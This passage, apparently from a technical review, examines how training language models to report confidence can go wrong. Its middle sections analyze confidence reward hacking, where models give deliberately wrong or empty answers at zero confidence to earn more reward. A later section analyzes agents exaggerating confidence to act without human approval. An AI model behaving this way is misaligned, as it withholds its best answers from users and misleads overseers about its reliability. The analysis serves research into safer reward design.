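| 80% reply, also divided by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| 90% reply, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without the division, training favours the honest 80% reply. The 90% reply scores better four times out of five, but its losses are more than five times as large as its gains. The division makes gains and losses the same size, so training favours the reply that scores better more often, which here is the 90% one. *GradAlign* (2026) makes the same point about groups of two replies, where normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

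Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the effect for yes-or-no events. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\sigma_0$ when it does not. In large groups, normalized training moves forecasts towards a distorted target $\tilde p$ instead of the true probability $p$, where

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

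In the example, $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is $0.085/0.015$, or about 5.7. The true odds are 4 to 1, so the target's odds are about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

The distortion gets worse as training goes on. Under any smooth proper rule, raising an honest forecast of $q$ slightly gains score if the event happens and loses score if it doesn't, in the ratio $(1-q)$ to $q$. If the replies cluster tightly around $q$, then $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $q/(1-q)$. For an event with an 80% chance, replies near 80% give target odds of $4\times4=16$, or 94%. Once the replies reach 94%, the target odds are $4\times16=64$, or 98%. The forecasts keep moving toward certainty unless the event has exactly a 50% chance.

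Bereket and Leskovec found this drift in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. Under normalized GRPO with a log-score reward, forecasts ended at the lowest or highest number available, 1% or 99%. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Its ECE on new genes was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was 67% and 68%, so a test that checked only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50% would have missed the problem. (The score of the normalized model on a separate validation set had started falling early in training, so stopping sooner would have limited the damage.)

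In a 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with normalization, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the extreme forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. But without normalization, some replies mixed languages or turned into gibberish, so the team added penalties for this.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the derivation to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift it between options. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and then forecast. Their Brier score adds the squared errors over all options, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). With a Brier reward, the trained model scored 0.763 with normalization and 0.673 without it, but over half of that gap came from 121 unusable replies, which received the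 worst possible score. With a log reward, unusable replies were rare in both versions, and the gap was still similar, at 0.779 with normalization and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with normalization worsened the score under both rewards.

The August 2026 comparison of five rules left out the division for this reason. It also left out a common penalty for moving too far from the original model, because that penalty competes with the score. The division should do less harm when a model rates its own answers to factual questions, because right and wrong answers can then appear in the same group, and the algorithm divides their scores by the same number.

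### Training the search as well as the forecast

A forecaster that can look things up can improve its score by finding more evidence, as well as by judging its evidence better. Ye and colleagues divide the expected shortfall of a forecast into two gaps, both of which a proper score penalizes. The information gap comes from evidence the model failed to find, and the reporting gap comes from misjudging the evidence it has.

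One study trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking it to forecast each event at several dates before the event resolved. For each forecast, the model could read only articles published by that date. Its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. With one forecast date per event, the score fell only to 0.668. The market's forecasts still had a better log score than the model's.

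To separate the effect of finding better articles from that of using them better, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to four models that could not search. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles from the trained model. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. When both models saw only the question, the trained model scored 0.035 better, so some of the improvement did not require evidence.

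*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also used a Brier reward to train a model that searches, using about 2,100 Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and the average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, the trained model scored 0.254, about the same as the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. However, a forecaster can score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%.

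### Judging biological hypotheses

Scientific experiments are another source of outside events. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built EDB-Bio, a set of about 96,000 hypotheses from three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. The model receives a hypothesis, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene", and up to 16 results from related experiments. It then estimates the probability that the experiment testing the hypothesis directly, which it is not shown, supports the hypothesis. The researchers selected the hypotheses so that half in each area were supported.

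GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities of support were too low, not that they were too close to 50%. Suppose a model assigns 45% to hypotheses that are true 70% of the time, and 15% to hypotheses that are true 30% of the time. Its ranking is useful, but its Brier score is about 0.25. If it assigned 70% and 30% instead, its score would be 0.21.

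Low probabilities might be sensible outside the benchmark. Most gene and drug combinations have no strong effect, and a model that has learned this will give probabilities that are too low on a set in which half the hypotheses are true. Igoe and colleagues therefore told the models to start from a prior probability of 50%. This improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse, so not knowing the base rate explains only part of the problem.

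Training on a proper score helped more. The researchers trained several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and called them Ibis0. Two versions wrote out a probability and were trained with a Brier reward, one with written reasoning and one without. A third produced a single number instead of text and was trained directly on the log score. All three had Brier scores below 0.25 in every area. The single-number version had the best Brier score, 0.177, and the best AUROC, 0.82. The versions trained with a Brier reward had the lowest calibration error, 0.032, compared with 0.066 for the single-number version. Written reasoning did not help after training.

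Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities brought their calibration close to Ibis0's. Igoe and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to questions with known answers and then uses it to convert each stated probability. Rescaling could not improve the AUROC, because it keeps the hypotheses in the same order, whereas training also improved discrimination. This is a better argument for training than their objection that rescaling requires known answers, since training requires far more of them.

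A model with a good overall score could still overreact to individual results. Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one result at a time and compared the size of each change in the forecast with the size the outcomes justified. On their scale, 1 is the right size and lower values mean overreaction. The untrained model scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. The version of Ibis0 trained with a Brier reward and no reasoning scored 0.89, while the single-number version scored only 0.41 despite having the best Brier score.

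Calibrated probabilities also helped with choosing experiments, but only when a program made the choice. The program used Ibis0's probabilities to estimate how much each of 16 possible experiments would reduce uncertainty, then picked the one with the largest estimated reduction. Its first choice gained about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best prompted frontier model. The comparison favours the program because the researchers also used a version of Ibis0 to measure information. When they asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run, it chose no better than the other models.

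### Whether calibration carries over to new subjects

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained the single-number version on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the drug experiments but only 26% on the genetic associations. When they separated the two components of the score, they found that calibration carried over to the new area but discrimination did not, because the model lacked the knowledge needed to separate more likely hypotheses from less likely ones.

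This is weaker evidence for a general skill than it seems. Half of the hypotheses in each of the three areas were true, so a model could stay calibrated in a new area by centring its forecasts on 50%, even if it knew nothing about the subject. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may account for the transfer. A stricter test would move the model to an area where, for example, only 10% of hypotheses are true, without telling it the new rate.

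## Deliberately wrong answers that earn a higher reward

A weather forecaster cannot keep tomorrow dry to improve a score, but a model that rates its own answers can do something similar. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model can write "banana" and state a confidence of 0%. The answer is certain to be wrong, so the Brier loss is zero, the best possible. (An agent that acts after making a forecast has a similar opportunity.)

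The proof of propriety compares different reports about one fixed event, so this doesn't contradict it. For the event "banana is the right answer", 0% is the honest report. The proof doesn't cover the choice between events, where a scoring rule favours events the model is sure about. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer with 30% confidence earns −0.21 on average under the Brier score and −0.61 under the log score. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, earns 0 under both.

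Tan and colleagues call it confidence reward hacking when a model gives a wrong or empty answer with near-zero confidence because this earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. Such answers are "deliberate" only in that training makes them more common because they earn more, and the model need not intend anything. The stated confidence is calibrated and may well be honest, but the user doesn't get the model's best answer.

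Training on a scoring rule alone reliably produces this behaviour. Damani and colleagues further trained a model that had answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, using only a Brier reward on the whole reply. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on four datasets with only a Brier or log reward. Its accuracy never exceeded 0.03%, but its ECE was about 0.005, close to perfect calibration.

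### How much a right answer has to earn

Adding a correctness reward makes sure errors less attractive, but it has to be large enough compared with the scoring rule. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ honestly. The expected Brier loss is $p(1-p)$, and a correctness reward of 1 adds $p$ on average. The expected reward is then

$$\text{correctness minus one Brier term: } p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

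$$\text{correctness minus two Brier terms: } p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p$$

$$\text{correctness plus the log score: } p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a reward of 0 in each case, so an honest attempt is worthwhile only when its expected reward is positive.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
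|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With one Brier term, as in the RLCR reward, an honest attempt always earns more than an answer that is sure to be wrong, unless the model has no chance of being right. With two Brier terms, the attempt earns more only if its chance of being right is above 50%. In general, the threshold with $k \ge 1$ Brier terms is $1-1/k$, so with four terms the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%.

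A model could also give its best answer in some replies and gibberish in the others, and lower its stated confidence to match, a strategy described by Tan and colleagues. Suppose its best answer has a 40% chance of being right and the reward has two Brier terms. Always answering properly earns an expected reward of −0.08, doing so half the time and reporting 20% earns −0.12, and never doing so earns 0. The expected reward for honest reports is a convex function of accuracy, so the best choice is always full effort or none. A model therefore maximises its reward by trying on questions where its chance of being right is above the break-even point and failing on purpose where it is below.

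### The condition for a safe reward

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of the RLCR reward. For any answer $y$ with a probability $p_y$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p_y$. Among answers with honest confidences, it is highest for the answer with the largest $p_y$. They extend this to rewards of the form $\lambda a - S(q,a)$, where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $S$ is a proper loss and $\lambda$ is the size of the correctness reward. The second property then holds exactly when

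$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } p.$$

Tan and colleagues allow the reward for being right to vary with confidence. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest attempt earns $V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$ on average. Its slope is

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\big[p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\big]=f(p)-g(p).$$

The bracket is zero because, under a proper rule, a tiny change to an honest report does not change the average reward. So if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every level of confidence, improving the model's answers always raises its average reward.

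The formal theorem covers smooth rewards. It says that honest reports and best answers are optimal, though possibly tied with alternatives, if and only if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}=h(q),\qquad h(q)\le 0,\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+).$$

The first two conditions make the reward proper, so that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition compares right and wrong answers at a confidence just above zero. If the right answer earns at least as much there, it also does at every higher confidence, because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises. If $h(q)$ is also below zero throughout, the only optimum is to give the best answer and report confidence honestly. A plain correctness reward satisfies the weaker version, since it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but it also gives no reason to report any particular confidence.

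The last condition makes a reward easy to check. With one Brier term, right and wrong answers given with zero confidence both earn 0, so the reward barely meets the condition. With two Brier terms, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward fails. The log score also fails, because at 1% confidence a right answer earns 1 − 4.6 = −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

Damani and colleagues summarize their result as holding for bounded scoring rules, but a bound is neither sufficient nor necessary. Two Brier terms are bounded, yet they need a correctness reward of at least 2. The Brier-log hybrid, one of the rewards in Tan and colleagues' experiments, gives $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It has no lower bound, but it satisfies the theorem. Its unlimited penalty for confident errors does no harm, since a model can avoid it by lowering its confidence. The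 log score fails because it also has an unlimited penalty for right answers given with low confidence, which makes being right on a hard question worse than being wrong.

### Collapse on some datasets and not on others

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath contain math problems. The other two are HotpotQA and a modified version of it, in which easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. The table shows accuracy after training.

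| Test questions | Correctness reward | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

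The reward with one Brier term gave accuracy close to what the correctness reward gave everywhere. On modified HotpotQA, the log version reduced accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. Two Brier terms reduced accuracy less, as expected from their lower break-even point, and the relative loss was again largest on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

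The differences between datasets fit the break-even points fairly well. With a correctness reward, the model was right about two-thirds of the time on BigMath and HotpotQA, and those datasets showed little damage. On DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, its overall accuracy was about 42%, below the break-even point for both unsafe rewards. The hard third of BigMath is an exception, because the model was right on only 32% of those problems with a correctness reward, yet the log version lowered this only to 27%. Accuracy can understate hacking, since a model loses few right answers by deliberately missing questions it would almost certainly have got wrong anyway.

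Developers could easily miss partial hacking because overall accuracy can still rise. Reinforcement learning with two Brier terms raised the model's accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions from 27.9% to 28.6%. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 53% on easy questions but fell on medium and hard ones. A correctness reward would have raised overall accuracy to 42%.

Deliberately wrong answers even improve scores on the usual calibration measures. On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the log version had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the model trained with one Brier term. Its Brier score was 0.04 instead of 0.20, but its accuracy was only 9.5%. The problem is visible in the average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score. The log-trained model scores 0.05 and the other 0.21.

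### Conflicting results with the log score

Damani and colleagues also compared the Brier and log versions, and saw a collapse only in an artificial task. They showed Qwen2.5-7B up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and asked it to predict the next draw. The Brier version reached an accuracy of 34.4%. After training, the log version almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, which brought its accuracy, Brier score and ECE to zero. The prompt had included this reply as an option if the model was very unsure. The experiment therefore shows that training reinforces the strategy when the prompt describes it, but not that a model would find it unaided.

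On HotpotQA, the log version was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of hacking there and suggest that whether hacking occurs depends on the data and the size of the model.

Their comparison might have missed selective hacking. They trained on questions with missing paragraphs but reported the log version's HotpotQA accuracy on questions with both relevant paragraphs present, where the model had the best chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues' results for another model, Qwen3-4B, show that a small gap on easy questions can accompany a larger one on hard questions. On the easy questions of modified HotpotQA, its accuracy was 62.8% with the log version and 66.6% with the correctness reward, a gap about as small as the one Damani and colleagues found. On the hard questions, its accuracy was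 10.5% with the log version and 21.3% with the correctness reward. According to a second model used as a judge, the log-trained model declined to answer 66% of the hard questions, compared with 6% after training for correctness.

Damani and colleagues also tested on six unfamiliar datasets, where average accuracy was 53.6% with the log version and 53.9% with the correctness reward. This is evidence against a widespread collapse, but the model may still have abandoned questions it would have got wrong anyway.

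The outcome also depends on the model. The log version reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on DeepMath to zero, but Qwen3-4B reached 79% with the same dataset and reward. At that accuracy, honest attempts usually earn the higher reward. The comparison is imperfect because replies in an invalid format distorted several of Qwen3-4B's results on DeepMath, including the 45% accuracy of its correctness-trained version. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, reversed the predicted order on modified HotpotQA. The log version reached 42% accuracy, slightly more than the correctness reward's 40%, while two Brier terms brought it down to 30%. Gemma was trained for only 60 updates, compared with 500 for Qwen2.5-3B, which may have been too few for the log-trained model to learn the higher-reward strategy.

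Training can reinforce a reply only if the model sometimes produces it, and a model that starts out confident may rarely state low confidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely try low confidence values early in training, even after wrong answers. This lack of variety could delay or prevent hacking. It could also explain some of the differences between models, although neither study tested this.

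### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give correctness enough weight in the reward. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds an accuracy reward to keep the model from earning a high confidence reward by always giving the same wrong answer. The failures with two Brier terms show that such a reward can be too small to work.

Developers can also clip the confidence to keep the log score finite, but clipping alone does not remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues' training code converted whole-number confidences from 0 to 100 into probabilities between about 0.5% and 99.5%, which limited the worst log score to −5.3, and the log version still collapsed. If the lowest allowed confidence is $\varepsilon$, the correctness reward has to be at least $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ to remove the incentive.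 This minimum is 5.3 for a limit of 0.5% and 6.9 for a limit of 0.1%.

Tan and colleagues got the same effect by keeping the correctness reward at 1 and dividing the log score by $\ln 202$, or about 5.3. The collapse disappeared, and accuracy on modified HotpotQA was 41.9%. But the smaller scoring term weakens the incentive for calibration. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 90% instead of 70% now lowers its expected reward by 0.03 rather than 0.15. The ECE on modified HotpotQA was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the RLCR reward.

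A developer can also prevent the confidence reward from changing the answer, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. The developer then has to train the answers in some other way. When Damani and colleagues trained answers and confidence separately, calibration was worse than with RLCR.

Even a reward that satisfies the theorem may give the model little reason to attempt hard questions. Under RLCR, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 more than an answer that is certain to be wrong, compared with 0.10 more under a correctness reward. After RLCR-style training, Qwen3-4B still declined 25% of the hard questions in modified HotpotQA, close to the 27% it declined before training. Training for correctness reduced this to 6%. Accuracy on those questions was 18.9% after RLCR-style training and 21.3% after correctness training. The Brier-log hybrid rewards attempts even less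 when the chance of success is low. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 26% on DeepMath with this reward, compared with 42% with the correctness reward. The weak incentive may be the reason, but a single training run cannot establish that.

For some uses, a developer may prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 20% chance of being right. The same mathematics can set a threshold for attempting an answer. If the correctness reward is $b$, between 0 and 1, and the penalty is one Brier term, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2-(1-b)p$ on average. This is more than the zero earned by declining only if $p$ is above $1-b$. With a correctness reward of 0.7, the model earns more by declining when its chance of being right is below 30%. Tan and colleagues give a general method for building such rewards, with a formula that sets the point where an honest attempt earns least. For the Brier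 score, that point is half the break-even point, or 15% in this example.

A safe reward also doesn't guarantee informative confidences. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, training with a squared-error reward lowered the ECE, but the model still stated only a few high confidence values. It mostly changed how often it used each value, which improved average calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern after RLCR training on mathematics and programming. Damani and colleagues' own results on HotpotQA look better, with many confidences between 0.4 and 0.8 and some at either end, so the problem may depend on the task. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, which replaces the written number with an output that the calibration loss can adjust directly. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration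 of the methods compared.

### Tilting errors towards too much or too little confidence

Rewards that satisfy the theorem can still differ in which kind of misreport they penalize more. Developers can choose this by changing the weight $w(t)=-h(t)$ that the reward puts on each confidence level $t$. The Brier score weights all levels equally. The hybrid's weight is $1/(1-t)$, which grows as $t$ approaches 1, so the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more.

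Tan and colleagues arranged such rewards on a spectrum. The plain correctness reward is at one end, followed by the Overconfidence-$k$ family, whose weight is proportional to $1/(1+kt)$, so it falls as confidence rises. The RLCR reward is in the middle. Next comes the Underconfidence-$k$ family, which mirrors Overconfidence-$k$, and the hybrid is at the far end. The losses in the table are calculated from the formulas for a model with a 70% chance of being right. The last two columns show how far Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy after training.

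| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% | Overconfidence on BigMath | Overconfidence on modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 points | 55 points |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 18 points | 23 points |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 4 points | 1 point |
| Correctness − Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 points | 6 points |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 points | 6 points |
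| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 1 point | 5 points |

Models near the overconfident end became more overconfident, as Tan and colleagues predicted, but the reward's tilt toward overconfidence may explain little of this. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a report that is 20 points too low only 1.5 times as much as one that is 20 points too high, and these penalties are only about 15% and 10% of the Brier loss, respectively. The model was already very overconfident before reinforcement learning, so a reward that barely penalizes any misreport would leave much of that overconfidence in place.

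The other four rewards differ by only a few points, and their order changes between datasets. On modified HotpotQA, Overconfidence-4 produced the least overconfident model of all. The tilt also cannot correct for a change in difficulty. On ordinary HotpotQA, even the hybrid left the model overconfident by 11 points, perhaps because the training set included easy and medium questions while every test question was hard.

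## Hedging when the report affects other rewards

Even a model that always gives its best answer can misstate its confidence if the confidence it reports affects a reward other than its score. Hedging here means shifting a reported probability away from the belief to gain another payoff. This differs from everyday hedging, such as writing "perhaps", which may be honest. Economists have studied the problem because they often pay the same person for a decision and for a prediction about its result.

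### Predictions as insurance

Suppose a player and a partner each pick A or B. The player earns 10 dollars if their picks match and another 10 dollars for correctly guessing the partner's pick. The player has picked A.

| Player's guess | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 dollars | 0 dollars |
| B | 10 dollars | 10 dollars |

A player who thinks the partner has a 60% chance of picking A expects 12 dollars from guessing A. Guessing B pays only 10 dollars, but with certainty, so the false guess insures the player's own pick. If four times the money is worth only twice as much to the player, guessing B is better unless the chance of A is above about 71%.

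Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people hedge in this way. In their first experiment, students in London chose between a safe 10 points and trusting a partner, which earned them 14 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. They also guessed how many of the nine other people in the session would cooperate, and a squared-error rule set the payment for the guess. Thirty students received both payments. Another 30 received one of the two, chosen at random, so a good result in one task could not make up for a bad result in the other.

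Hedging would have led students in the first group to trust more often, or to trust and then guess fewer cooperators. Neither happened. Sixteen students trusted in the first group and 17 in the second, and their average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18 cooperators. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. But the incentive to hedge was weak, since a moderately risk-averse player would have gained from it only within a narrow range of beliefs.

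The researchers then made the opportunity to hedge as obvious as they could, using a game in Copenhagen much like the one in the table. Of the 40 students who received both payments, 13 (32.5%) made a choice and insured it with a guess of maximum certainty, compared with 12 of the 74 (16.2%) who received one payment. The difference is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on a more powerful one. The questionnaires are more convincing, because 15 of the 40 students explained how the insurance worked, compared with 2 of the 74. Some students who had spotted the opportunity expected others to use it and chose their own move accordingly, so paying for guesses also changed the play of people who did not hedge.

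After small changes to the design, hedging was once again hard to detect. When students could only name their partner's likely choice, and not say how certain they were, the two groups hardly differed. When the researchers added a guess with a guaranteed payoff, many students took it, although hedging would have served them better.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in the working paper *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied how other rewards affect the probabilities people state. They asked 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, about dice rolls with known probabilities. The Brier payment was up to 4,000 CFA francs, about 9 dollars. Some participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

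With the smaller bonus, honestly reporting 80% for an event with an 80% chance earns 5,840 francs if it happens and 1,440 if it doesn't. Reporting 60% earns 5,360 or 2,560. The lower report loses 160 francs on average but adds 1,120 if the event doesn't happen, which is when the participant has least. A report of 25% would equalize the two totals, so theory predicts that risk-averse people shift their reports towards 25%. With the larger bonus, they should understate every probability. The participants did report lower probabilities for likely events, and the larger bonus had a larger effect. But the shifts were smaller than predicted, and reports for the least likely events hardly changed.

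Other participants could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, and a winning bet returned two or four times the stake. In theory, this can make a report useless. Raising a report $q$ slightly gains money if the event happens and loses money if it doesn't, in the ratio $(1-q)$ to $q$. For a bet that doubles the stake, the ratio is 1 to 1. A participant who stakes some but not all of the money does best when the two ratios are equal, which happens at a report of 50%, whatever the participant believes. In practice, reports rose less steeply with the probability when participants could bet, but they still rose. People who bet more on an event also tended to misreport its probability by more. The published article, *Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013), likewise concludes that stakes and betting opportunities distort reports in complex ways.

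Another group received a flat fee instead of the Brier payment. Their reports were noisier but less biased, which complicates the conclusion in Healy and Kagel's slides that the Brier payment worked better than none.

### A reward for sounding sure

The insurance motive should matter little in training, because the updates follow the average reward. The bonus in Ouagadougou depended on the event, not the report, so it added the same amount to the average whatever the participant said. Only someone who disliked risk had a reason to change the report. The extra point RLCR gives for a right answer is the same kind of stake, so it doesn't change the best confidence to report for a given answer.

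A reward that depends on the confidence itself is more harmful. Developers train many models on human ratings of their replies, and raters may prefer replies that sound sure. Suppose this adds $c$ times the stated confidence $q$ to a Brier reward. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2+cq.$$

Its slope in $q$ is $-2(q-p)+c$, which is zero at

$$q=p+\frac{c}{2}.$$

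With $c=0.2$, the best report is 10 points too high. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.12 if it reports 60% and −0.11 if it reports 70%. If its chance is at least 90%, it maximizes its reward by reporting 100%, so the user can no longer tell 91% from 99%. Below 90%, the reports still rank the answers correctly, and a developer who knew $c$ could subtract the 10 points to recover the model's actual confidence. Without the Brier term, the best report would always be 100%.

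The size of the shift depends on the scoring rule. With the log score and the same bonus, the best report for a 60% chance is about 65%. For a 99% chance, the best report is only 0.2 percentage points too high, because the log score penalizes small errors much more heavily near certainty.

Random payment, which removes the insurance motive in theory, would not help here. If the training program scored half the replies by the Brier rule and gave the other half the confidence bonus, the average reward would still contain both terms.

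Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove the general result. Let $G$ be the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected score, and add a smooth function $h(q)$ of the report. The slope of the expected reward is then

$$G''(q)(p-q)+h'(q).$$

At the honest report, the first term is zero, leaving only $h'(p)$. Honesty can be best for every belief only if $h'$ is zero everywhere, which means $h$ is constant. Any smooth bonus that varies with the report therefore breaks strict propriety, however small it is. This result applies to bonuses that depend only on the report. Adding a second proper score, which also depends on the outcome, preserves strict propriety.

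### Confidence as a permission slip

The paper is mainly about AI agents that must report high enough confidence to act without human approval. Suppose an agent may act alone if it reports at least an 80% chance of success, and acting alone is worth 0.01 on the scale of the Brier score. An agent with a 75% chance loses 0.0025 by reporting 80% and gains 0.01, so it does better by exaggerating. An agent with a 65% chance would lose 0.0225, so it does better by staying honest. The loss, $(0.8-p)^2$, equals the gain when the agent's true chance of success, $p$, is 70%.

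An overseer who knows the size of the gain can adjust for it. To approve only tasks with at least an 80% chance of success, the overseer requires a report of at least 90%. Agents whose chance is between 80% and 90% then all report 90%, so the overseer approves the right tasks even though those reports are false. This works only if the gain is the same for every task and no larger than 0.04. With a larger gain, some tasks with less than an 80% chance are approved even if the overseer requires a report of 100%.

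The trilemma in the title is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, always report its exact chance of success, and always get permission to act alone. Lovén and colleagues assume that the agent knows its chance of success, that the overseer does not, and that on some tasks the most useful action's chance of success is below the bar for acting alone. Given these assumptions, the theorem is nearly true by definition, since an agent that honestly reports a chance below the bar does not get permission. The result about the incentive to exaggerate is more informative.

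"Exact" has to mean exact for each task, because an agent that always reported its average success rate would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and could always act alone if that average met the threshold. Comparing reported confidence with actual success rates can reveal plain exaggeration, but only after many reports. By the paper's bound, about 600 reports are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with error rates of 5%, and four times as many are enough for a 5-point exaggeration.

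One remedy is to have a separate critic, trained only on the Brier score, estimate the confidence. The critic's reward doesn't depend on approval, but it needs as much information about the task as the agent has. Another remedy is to enforce honest reports and pass tasks below the confidence threshold to a trusted person or a better model.

Lovén and colleagues tested such a bonus by selecting among a model's replies instead of training the model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 replies to each of 100 questions. For each question, a program picked the reply with the best combination of a Brier score and a bonus for stating a confidence above the bar. With the largest bonus, the Brier loss of the selected replies was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's success rate was below a bar of 70%, 66% of the replies selected with the bonus stated a confidence between 70% and 80%,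 compared with 19% of replies without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

The program followed a formula that included the bonus, so the experiment shows how selection distorts a set of replies, but not whether a model would learn to exaggerate. The confidences were taken from the probabilities the model gave to its words. Its written confidences were useless for this experiment because, in an earlier run, 93% of the selected replies had a written confidence of 100%.

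Training might not always find the exaggerated report. Suppose the bonus applies only to reports of at least 80%, and the model's honest report is 71%. If it tries 75%, it loses score and gains no bonus, so training pushes it back toward 71%. The bonus can reinforce exaggeration only after the model tries a report of at least 80%. If the bonus instead rises smoothly with the report, even a small exaggeration earns more total reward than the honest report.

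### A weak test with a sycophantic reward

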